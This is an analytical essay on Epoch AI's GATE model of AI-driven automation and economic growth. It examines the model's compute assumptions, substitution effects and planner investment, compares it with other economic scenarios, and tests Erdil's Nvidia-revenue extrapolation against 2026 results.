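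The extra inference compute these tasks need shrinks quickly as training runs grow. A run of 10^32 lowers the multiplier on the hardest of them from 100,000 to 1,000, and a run of 10^33.5 removes it. Davidson found that a shortage of inference compute rarely delayed automation in his model. In GATE, a shortage can delay automation of the newest tasks, though usually not for long. Erdil's article separately estimates how much compute an entire AI workforce would need.

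### How well the trade-off fits reasoning models

GATE's exchange rate between training and inference looks cautious. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, earlier studies found that an extra order of magnitude of inference compute is often worth half to one order of magnitude of training compute, which corresponds to an m between 1 and 2. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this on models released up to 2026. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (chunks of text) to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300.

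Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute is probably even smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token. With an m of 1.4 and the same limit on inference, the 10^31 run would reach 71% of tasks.

There are two reasons not to make that change without also changing the limit. First, the comparison covers one order of magnitude of training compute, whereas GATE applies the trade-off over two and a half. Second, Ruiloba Portilla found that in every period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Epoch AI also says the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. GATE should have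 a limit, but nobody has shown that it is as high as 10^5 for ordinary work.

The ceiling also isn't fixed in reality, since newer models can make use of more thinking than older ones could. On most of the tests, the number of tokens that gave the best score generally grew from one half-year to the next, though it did not on a test of reasoning over long documents. GATE gives the 2025 model and the 2035 model the same multiplier, so it probably exaggerates what reasoning could do at the start and may understate it later.

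The more serious problem is that GATE applies the same exchange rate to every task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which had used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Two models are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that extra thinking is a poor substitute for training when tasks are hard. GATE relies on extra thinking for those tasks, so the step from 17% to 55% is probably too large.

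The equation is more accurate about falling prices. Suppose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in the February 2026 essay, and software improves by 70% a year, as in GATE. The largest training run then grows about sixfold a year in effective terms, and the surcharge falls about 37-fold. Better software and cheaper chips also reduce the cost of each effective operation, so a task in this range should become about 80 times cheaper every year. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests had fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, since leaving out an outlying threshold and weighting the rest by precision gives 27-fold, and estimates for individual tests range from 9-fold to 900-fold. Still, the evidence supports GATE's prediction that the amount of computing needed to perform a task can fall sharply within a year.

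### Reinforcement learning as ordinary training

GATE adds all training compute to one continuous run and has no separate quantity for the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Each operation raises C_T by the same amount, whether a developer uses it to train a model on text, to have it practise particular tasks or to reward good answers.

This misses how suddenly a new kind of training can improve models. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on tests such as GPQA and competition mathematics, reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. GATE could represent such a jump only as gradually improving software, and it would apply the gain to all tasks equally. But these tests have answers that a computer can easily check, which makes it easy to reward success, while much paid work has no such answers.

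The formula also omits inference that happens during training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference compute that improves a finished model's performance from inference compute that a laboratory uses to train the next model. In the second case, a model might think for a long time about many problems, and the developer would then train a similar-sized model to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way.

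If this worked for most jobs, developers could avoid the 100,000-fold increase in running compute without training a 10^33.5 model, and GATE would greatly overestimate running costs. Ruiloba Portilla found that cheap inference and smaller models had made the method practical, but could not tell from the data whether companies were using it on a large scale. The method should help most where a computer can identify good answers. GATE's predicted automation is therefore likely to be too slow for work such as programming and mathematics, and too fast for work whose quality is hard to judge.

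### The training runs of 2026

On the default settings, new automation begins once the largest training run reaches 1.1 × 10^28 effective FLOP. No one has directly measured the largest runs of 2026 in these units, but growth rates give a rough idea of their size. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These figures fit well with 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute.

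Growth at that rate from 5 × 10^25 at the start of 2025 gives about 6 × 10^26 physical FLOP by the end of 2026. Better software would raise this to between 2 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 effective FLOP, depending on whether algorithms improved by 70% or by 200% a year. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so GATE's starting figure was a year old. Counting from that date gives between 7 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 effective FLOP. The largest runs were therefore between a sixth and nearly twice the necessary size.

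GATE reaches the same point easily. It starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, so its planner could supply the whole run in about 14 months by diverting that compute to training. Real companies, however, share the world's chips with one another and with their customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

The curve is flat up to the threshold, which can't be literally true. *GATE* cites a 2023 study suggesting that current AI could automate some tasks that older systems couldn't. But the error may be small relative to the whole economy. Davidson calculated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the leading AI companies had revenues of about $20 billion a year in December 2025, growing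 about fourfold annually. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, but automation of this size would hardly show on a curve that starts at 10%.

GATE's curve will be much easier to check above the threshold. If the largest run grows almost tenfold a year, as GATE's date of 2034 implies, AI should become able to do another 14% or so of the world's tasks each year. Cost would be no obstacle at first, because even with the maximum surcharge, one H100 could do the work of about 40 people on the easiest new tasks. Firms might take years to reorganise around such AI, a delay that GATE leaves out, so slow adoption alone wouldn't disprove the curve. Tests on real jobs are a better check on what AI can do, although they mostly cover work done on a computer.

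## The growth GATE predicts and why its authors distrust the numbers

GATE's default settings produce world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call that extremely unlikely, although both worked on the model. The figure depends on the world putting about a quarter of its output into AI from 2025 on, which has not happened. GATE's account of how growth responds to automation is more credible than its dates. Economists at Anthropic have since used a very different model and got results close to those of GATE's cautious runs.

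### Why the remaining tasks hold growth back

GATE combines the work done on every task into one quantity, effective labour, W:

W = (average of w^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here w is the number of workers on a task, human and digital together. The substitution parameter, ρ, determines how far extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. *GATE* allows only negative values, which means that tasks depend on one another, and they do so more strongly the further ρ is below zero. The default is −0.65. A second equation adds K, the stock of buildings, machines and other ordinary capital:

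output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

A is a constant that makes the equation match world output of $110 trillion at the start. Doubling effective labour and capital together doubles output, but doubling effective labour alone raises it by only 57%.

Tasks whose productivity lags therefore limit total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. If architectural drawings became free, a builder would still need bricklayers for every house.

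Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities, and the people who used to do them move to the other 70%. Each remaining task then has 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many workers as before. The unlimited tasks add nothing to the average, because an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. Effective labour is therefore

(0.7 × 1.43^−0.65)^(1/−0.65) ≈ 2.5

times its original level, and output rises 2.5^0.65 ≈ 1.8-fold before other capital grows. Unlimited free labour on almost a third of all tasks doesn't even double output.

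| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Effective labour, as a multiple | Output before other capital grows, as a multiple | Extra output from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 3.1 | 3.4% |
| 70% | 21 | 7.3 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 345 | 45 | 19% |

The multiples compare each case with an economy that has no automation. GATE starts close to the first row, because AI can already do 10% of tasks and compute is sufficient to run several thousand digital workers per person on those tasks. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from there to 30% would raise output only about 1.5-fold.

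Each of these gains also happens only once. If automation stopped at 30%, other capital would eventually catch up and output would level off at about 2.5 times its original level. Output would then grow only as fast as the workforce, which is 0.25% a year in GATE. For growth to stay at 20% a year around the 30% mark, the automated share has to keep rising by five to eight percentage points a year, depending on how quickly other capital grows.

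The 1.8-fold gain is sensitive to ρ. At −5, the lowest value users can choose, the gain shrinks to 1.3-fold, and at −0.2, the highest, it becomes fourfold. Epoch's default ρ is a rough midpoint of published estimates for the economy as a whole, which may not apply to individual tasks. If workers couldn't switch to other tasks, the default ρ would give a gain of only 1.4-fold.

### Labour that money can buy

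The bottleneck disappears once AI can do every task. Investment can then increase labour just as it increases machinery, and doubling the stock of chips and other capital doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already examined the effect on growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They defined explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes mere recovery from a disaster.

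Erdil and Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect it. First, AI could speed up research, and better technology would raise output, which would pay for more AI. Second, the digital workforce could grow very fast even without technological progress. Third, if AI took over many tasks within a short period, output would jump, as it does between the rows of the table. GATE includes only the second and third mechanisms.

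For the growth of the digital workforce, Erdil and Besiroglu used a simple model in which technology is constant and AI can do all work. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ (savings rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimated that hardware able to match the computation of a human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved more.

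The calculation assumes that digital workers wear out slowly. If 30% of them wore out each year, the rate GATE uses for chips, the same savings and costs would give growth of about 13%. But if compute also became ten times cheaper, growth would exceed 100%. The argument therefore depends much more on the price of compute, and on software as efficient as the brain, than on unusually high savings.

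Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections. They took regulation most seriously, though they thought it would need lasting global coordination to work. They also worried about inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy. By default, GATE gives land and natural resources no role in production, so they never limit growth in the model. Erdil and Besiroglu found other objections weak or too vague to quantify, including the idea that people will insist on human-made goods. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

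### A planner that invests a quarter of world output

Each year GATE's social planner divides output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. It also divides compute between training and inference. It discounts future consumption by 5% a year, and it values an extra dollar less when people are richer. Doubling a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth about 63% less. Under the standard rule for such a planner, if consumption per person is growing at 20% a year, an investment is worth making only if it returns

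5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34%

a year, where 1.45 is the parameter behind the 63%. Few real investments return that much, but in GATE investment in automation does.

Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. *GATE* (2025), the launch announcement, put the figure at nearly $20 trillion. The world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so spending heavily to get it sooner can pay off. Much of the money would be lost to the surcharge for building quickly. In the first year, $20 trillion spent on chips would buy about five times the existing stock, while $200 billion would buy 1.3 times the stock.

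Growth in the default run can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it becomes explosive once AI can do 50 to 70%. Epoch gives no year for full automation in the launch announcement, the technical paper or Potlogea and Ho's article. Its closest estimate, made cautiously in the announcement, is two decades for automating most tasks. The AI Futures Project got its date of 2034 from its own reading of the model.

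Potlogea and Ho had expected the Baumol effect to restrain growth much more than it did, so they tested three optional settings that slow the growth the model predicts.

The first allows for the fact that a company can't capture all the benefits of its research, because competitors learn from it. The planner undervalues research spending by a chosen factor, 10 in this test, and keeps to its plan even when research turns out better than expected. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner considers it equally likely that AI will stop at 30% of tasks or eventually do them all. The third prevents people from changing tasks.

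With all three add-ons switched on, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century, and it became explosive around full automation. The add-ons show how caution and a rigid labour market would affect growth, but they leave out the case that matters most to sceptics, in which AI never manages some of the work. The planner may fear that automation will stop at 30%, but in the model AI always becomes able to do every task eventually.

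### Why 23% growth in 2027 is so unlikely

Potlogea and Ho called the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch had earlier warned against reading GATE's results as precise predictions. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast on the model, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise that fast on average across every kind of work, including mining ore by hand and cleaning. Fradkin doubted that housing or medical trials could speed up so much in two years.

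The most obvious problem is the investment. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 80 times the $305 billion that GATE's starting values give for actual spending. By 2026, companies were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. That is about five times GATE's starting figure for chips and data centres, but only a twenty-fifth of the planner's AI spending for 2025.

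Potlogea and Ho couldn't fully explain the gap. Allowing for research that benefits competitors barely changed the planner's initial investment. Adding uncertainty about automation cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still more than $16 trillion. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes, be unsure what automating physical work will cost, or follow one another. They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

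The evidence for that conclusion is weak. By default, GATE's planner is certain that AI will automate everything, knows how much compute this will take, and plans its spending 160 years ahead. Almost any investor in that position would spend heavily, so the gap may come more from the planner's certainty than from real investors' mistakes. The large rise in spending since then suggests that investors had been too cautious, but not that they should have spent 80 times as much.

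Real investment is so far below what GATE's planner would spend that growth in 2027 will not be much of a test of the rest of the model. If growth is 3%, the assumptions about spending and the compute it buys will have failed, but the link from automation to growth will remain untested. The investment gap may also help explain how Erdil could lead the work on GATE and still expect remote work to take two decades to automate. A planner that controls world output can reach full automation much sooner than companies that have to earn or raise the money.

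### What the model leaves out

Some of GATE's omissions make its predicted growth too fast. The model assumes that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other special equipment, which *GATE* acknowledges is unrealistic. About 62% of American workers are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of this work but no physical work. By GATE's equations, output would rise about fivefold if everyone displaced moved into the remaining jobs, and about 2.7-fold if nobody did. A lack of robots would therefore limit the boom rather than prevent it, though the limit would be lower in countries where more people do physical work.

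GATE also leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI and any regulation that protects jobs, although *GATE* mentions that regulation might protect lawyers and judges. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model omits slow adoption, but warn that adding one obstacle after another could force it towards a desired answer. That warning is fair for arbitrary adjustments, but slow adoption is well documented. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the work in the tasks it affected.

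Several economists have criticised the single substitution parameter. Benzell and Fradkin objected that it applies equally to every pair of tasks, so trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as one step in a job can replace another. They found the curve linking compute to automation just as arbitrary. Fradkin also questioned whether automating a task always adds much to output. For example, the podcast has automatic transcripts, but the hosts probably wouldn't have made any without the software, so it saved them no labour.

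In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub objected that GATE holds ρ constant over time. AI that first does routine work and makes experienced staff more valuable may later replace or supervise them. Golub thought letting ρ change could overturn many of the model's qualitative results. He also criticised GATE for leaving out new tasks that people might take up as AI does the old ones.

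Golub was otherwise enthusiastic and expected GATE's treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark for economists. He called the planner a reasonable place to start because competition in sufficiently complete markets would lead to the same investment, except that some benefits of research spill over to others. But research could also harm others by causing political instability or producing dangerous weapons, and companies don't pay for that harm. A race for a monopoly can also make them invest too much. GATE's research add-on accounts only for underinvestment. The model also produces no wages, prices or interest rates, so economists can't compare its predictions with market expectations.

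Other omissions make growth too slow. Because A is constant, AI never improves technology outside computing, such as medicines or manufacturing methods. This excludes the first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three mechanisms. In their equations, growth accelerates without limit if the exponent on capital (which includes AI workers) plus the return to research exceeds 1. They took a return of about 0.32 from studies of the American economy, so an exponent above 0.68 is enough. The exponent would be 1 if doubling every input doubled output. Epoch left this mechanism out partly because unlimited growth would make the planner's problem very hard to solve.

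The omission probably matters little at first. Korinek and colleagues include the effect of AI on research, and even in their most extreme scenario it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. In that scenario, research still depends on physical tasks, and its gains take decades to accumulate.

In a review published as Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called GATE far too cautious about what happens once AI can do research itself, and objected to "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman AI. In GATE, better AI speeds up chip and software research only by making more money available for it, and extra money has little effect at the default settings. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms without much extra hardware. Even at the 95th-percentile settings, GATE predicted a slower acceleration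 than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt spent only about three hours on the paper, skipped parts of it, and wasn't always sure what the model included. But Potlogea and Ho agree that its treatment of AI research could be much more aggressive.

Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from criticism on both sides, but the opposing errors needn't cancel out. GATE's predicted growth is likely to be too fast in the early years, when the missing robots and slow adoption matter most, and may be too slow later, when superhuman research and wider technical progress matter. GATE could therefore be wrong about both when growth accelerates and how fast it eventually becomes.

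### Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's scenarios

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) calculates the gain in productivity as roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on each. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the resulting gain for the United States at an extra 1.1 to 1.6% of GDP over ten years. GATE's default run adds many times that in a single year.

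The disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do. Korinek and colleagues show this by using nearly the same formula with different numbers. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks, and the saving is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour accounts for 60% of the economy, so the gain in productivity is about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3%

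The same formula gives about 14% with the numbers from their extreme scenario. Acemoglu relied on existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves, whereas in GATE the number of tasks and the savings both keep rising until AI can do everything. The low estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of AI that remains limited, but it doesn't rule out AI becoming able to do much more.

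Korinek and colleagues, including the growth economist Charles Jones, modelled three scenarios for the United States from 2026 to 2030. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the team assigns them no probabilities.

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
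| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work. Growth reaches 15.4% because AI adoption is so fast. The share of tasks done with AI rises from about 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% three and a half years later, or around eight percentage points a year, which is similar to the pace GATE needs for growth of 20%. GDP ends up 32% higher, but this also depends on the supply of capital. The gain would be 21% if capital responded much less to higher returns, and 43% if it could expand without any rise in returns.

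The extreme scenario is closer to GATE's cautious runs than to its default. GATE counts a task as automated if AI is able to do it. By that measure the scenario has reached 50% automation, because AI affects half of all tasks, even though people use it for only 60% of the work in them. GATE's default settings give about 30% growth at that point, twice the growth in the scenario. With all three add-ons, GATE gives 12% growth at 40% automation, which is much closer to the scenario.

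This is useful support because the two models differ in important ways. Korinek and colleagues' model has no all-powerful planner or robots, and it includes unemployment and slow adoption. It also has a slightly stronger Baumol effect, equivalent to a ρ of −1. But the agreement is only about how growth responds to rapid automation. Korinek and colleagues assumed the speed of automation, so their scenario is not evidence that AI will do half of cognitive work by 2030. The models are also not entirely independent, since Jones and Korinek both gave Epoch feedback on GATE.

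Most experts expect far less growth than this. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in every group, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected growth of 2.5% a year. Even if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only around 4%. This suggests they expect even highly capable AI to raise output much more slowly than it does in GATE.

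Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. It may take longer to tell the scenarios apart using GDP, because almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Ordinary growth in 2027 would be consistent with all three.

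## Extrapolating AI revenue to the value of all remote work

Erdil's case for a 20-year timeline starts from a much simpler calculation than GATE's. Erdil projected when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would equal the total wages of everyone who could work from home. If growth never slowed, this would take seven or eight years. The 20-year estimate depends on growth slowing, but by late 2026 Nvidia's growth had sped up.

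### Wages of $20 trillion a year

Erdil started with the United States, where workers receive about 60% of national income. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages. Multiplying national income by these two shares gives about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because such jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

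The size of the cut is a guess, but the result is plausible. It is about 40% of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn, a little below the American share.

Erdil also needed a trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and labour's share of the American economy moves so slowly that extrapolating it would give a timeline of a century or more. Erdil chose Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes its results every quarter and sells to AI laboratories, large technology companies and other buyers. Nvidia (2026) gives revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, the latest available when Erdil wrote. That is an annual rate of $157 billion, which seven doublings would raise to $20 trillion.

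### How much a slowdown matters

Seven doublings in seven or eight years means doubling about once a year. But Erdil pointed out that Nvidia's growth had looked more linear than exponential since early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic.

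Erdil preferred a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles. (On a straight line it falls by half.) If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1/0.7 years, or 1.43, and each later one is longer by the same factor:

1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26 years

This puts the threshold in 2051, about six years after Erdil's median. The article doesn't explain the difference, though the median is also based on a separate estimate of how much computing power AI workers would need.

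| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Time for all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 7 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 25% | 5.6 years | 19 years |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 26 years |
| 50% | 64 years | 127 years |

In the table, a 10% slowdown per doubling adds only about three years, and the wait reaches two decades only if growth slows by more than 25% per doubling. This contradicts Erdil's claim that the exact figure of 30% wasn't essential because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. On this argument alone, Erdil's 30% chance of full automation within ten years implies about a 70% chance that growth will slow by more than 10% per doubling.

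### The dotcom comparison

Erdil's main example of a sudden slowdown is the internet. Internet companies took in less than $1 billion in 1990 and $800 billion in 2000, so their revenue doubled about once a year. In 2025 their revenue was below $10 trillion. Erdil counted at most two further doublings after inflation, although a limit of $10 trillion would allow more than two and a half. Either way, growth became roughly ten times slower.

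The comparison shows that an industry can double every year for a decade and then nearly stop growing. It is weaker support for the path Erdil preferred, in which the growth rate falls by 30% at every doubling, because internet revenue kept up its pace through about ten doublings and then lost most of it at once. A similar slowdown in AI revenue would leave the date in the early 2030s if it came after revenue had passed $20 trillion, but delay it by many decades if it came before.

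Erdil doesn't expect AI to stall for good as the internet boom did, because reinvesting what AI produces should eventually speed up growth. But Erdil expects this speedup only after AI has automated much of the economy, which is too late to help revenue reach the threshold.

Sharmake posted a copy of the article to the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader objected that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it. Someone replied that growth had been fast because chip factories were switching from other customers to AI companies. The factories can do this only once, so the commenter expected the fast growth to end between 2027 and 2033. The switch is nearly complete at Nvidia, where data centres supplied about 93% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The factories that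 make its chips can still switch capacity from other customers, but eventually growth will require more factories. This limit is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the dotcom example, though it doesn't show how large the slowdown will be.

### Chip sales and the price of automated work

The reader who objected to the extrapolation also called Nvidia's revenue a bad proxy, because it measures the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces. Some of those resources come from Nvidia itself. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of other firms' obligations, mostly for a campus in Ohio that will lease Nvidia computing power to OpenAI. Critics call such deals circular financing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, replied that a shortage of compute, not of customer demand, was limiting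 the AI laboratories' growth. She also expected the largest laboratories to provide about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, a smaller share than the criticism might suggest, according to *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Nvidia could also lose sales while AI spending kept growing. The LessWrong post *p.b.'s Shortform* (p.b., 2024) describes three scenarios in which Nvidia loses its central role in AI. In one, all the big buyers switch to their own chips, as Google has. In another, China invades or blockades Taiwan. An invasion or blockade would hurt the whole industry, but if buyers switched to in-house chips, Nvidia's revenue growth would understate AI progress.

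The $20 trillion threshold is probably too high for a chipmaker. If companies sold $20 trillion of automated work a year, Nvidia would receive only part of the money, because those companies would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. In his argument about computing power, Erdil himself treats $10 trillion a year as generous spending on data-centre compute.

The price of the work could be much lower still. Employers now pay $20 trillion because people won't do the work for less. If several companies offered AI that could do the same jobs, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it. AI could then do every remote job while its sellers earned a small fraction of today's wages. The table shows how much this matters, again starting from early 2025 and assuming the first doubling takes one year.

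| Nvidia's yearly revenue when AI can do all remote work | Wait with no slowdown | Wait with a 30% slowdown per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 8 years | 33 years |
| $20 trillion | 7 years | 26 years |
| $10 trillion | 6 years | 17 years |
| $5 trillion | 5 years | 12 years |
| $2 trillion | 4 years | 6 years |

The last doublings take by far the longest on Erdil's preferred path, so lowering the threshold removes most of the wait. If the threshold is a tenth of the wage bill, AI revenue reaches it around 2031 even with a 30% slowdown.

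On the other hand, people should buy much more work if it becomes cheap. According to an Epoch AI essay on the consequences of automating remote work, the economy would double in size in the most conservative scenario and grow more than tenfold in an optimistic one that its author thought more likely. Customers would keep much of that gain, but sellers could still earn more than today's wage bill. The wage bill is also growing. If it rose by 3% a year, it would double within the 26 years, and the slowing path would need an eighth doubling, which would take another 12 years.

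Revenue also lags the event Erdil set out to predict, because it can reach $20 trillion only after employers have handed the jobs over to AI. This makes the projected date too late, and we can't tell from the revenue figures by how much. The date could also be too early, because companies buy chips for work they only hope AI will do. Chip sales could therefore rise for several years without AI becoming able to do much more.

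The objection about price weakens the argument most. Nobody knows what automated work will cost, and plausible estimates change the projected date by more than a decade.

### Nvidia's results since the forecast

In November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. The table compares Nvidia's 2026 results with Erdil's three paths, which all start from $39.3 billion in January 2025. The figure of $81.6 billion for the quarter to April 2026 appears in ebizLatam's *NVIDIA reporta ingresos récord impulsados por la demanda de IA* (2026). The linear path adds $5 billion to each quarter's revenue, which is Erdil's $20 billion at an annual rate.

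| Quarter ending | Actual revenue | Doubling every year | 30% slowdown per doubling | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $68 billion | $79 billion | $79 billion | $59 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion | $94 billion | $89 billion | $64 billion |
| July 2026 | $96 billion | $111 billion | $100 billion | $69 billion |
| October 2026 | $116 billion | $132 billion | $113 billion | $74 billion |

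Linear growth is clearly wrong. In the latest quarter alone, annualised revenue rose by $78 billion, about four times the increase Erdil had observed.

Steady doubling and a gradual slowdown are harder to tell apart, because they are identical until the first doubling is complete. October's revenue looks closest to the slowing path, but that depends on how long the seven doublings would take under steady growth, and Erdil's range was seven to eight years. If they take eight years, steady growth predicts $114 billion for October, and a 30% slowdown from the same starting pace predicts $102 billion. October's revenue then fits steady growth much better.

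The growth rate is more informative than the level. On the slowing path in the table, revenue would have risen by 71% in the year to October 2026. It rose by 103% instead, up from 73% in the year to January. Revenue nearly tripled in 21 months, and its growth did not slow as expected.

Applying Erdil's three assumptions to the October figure gives new dates, which are not Erdil's own. Revenue of $463 billion a year is 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion:

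- If it doubles every year, it gets there in early 2032, about when Erdil's calculation said it would.
- If the next doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30% with each one, it takes 14 years, until about the end of 2040.
- If it keeps rising by the same amount as in the past year, $235 billion, it takes 83 years, until about 2110.

The slowing path now ends ten years earlier than it did when it started from January 2025, because every doubling at full speed removes one of the very long doublings at the end. Someone who still believes in the original path can keep the 2051 date, but must expect growth to fall sharply very soon.

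Nvidia expects a milder slowdown. It has forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, which would bring revenue for the fiscal year to about $424 billion, 96% more than the year before. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company expects growth of about 75% in the following year. Measured in doublings per year, growth would slow by about 17%. If it slowed by another 17% with each later doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion around 2035.

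This is Nvidia's forecast of its own sales, and the $130 billion includes an extra week. Over a normal 13-week quarter it would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the October quarter. But Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and beat that by 7%. According to Gerut, chief executive Jensen Huang told investors in August, when the forecast for the following year was still 70% growth, that demand was growing much faster and that supply was the limit. If so, current growth reflects how quickly factories can expand more than how much AI work customers want.

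### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' sales reflect payment for finished work more closely than chip sales do, and the AI Futures Project also uses them in forecasting. These sales have grown faster than Erdil expected in March 2025. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's sales alone had passed $30 billion a year, the low end of what Erdil had predicted for the leading AI companies in 2028 or 2029.

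OpenAI's growth then stalled, at least briefly. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal target. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of its newest model. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

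Annualised revenue is an informal measure that extrapolates sales from a short period to a whole year, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the figure combines subscription income with projected customer usage. By this measure, revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. If we count this as three months of growth and add the two flat months that followed, OpenAI was still growing about 2.6-fold a year, faster than Nvidia. Two months are too few to establish a new trend, but a longer plateau would be serious evidence for Erdil's slowdown.

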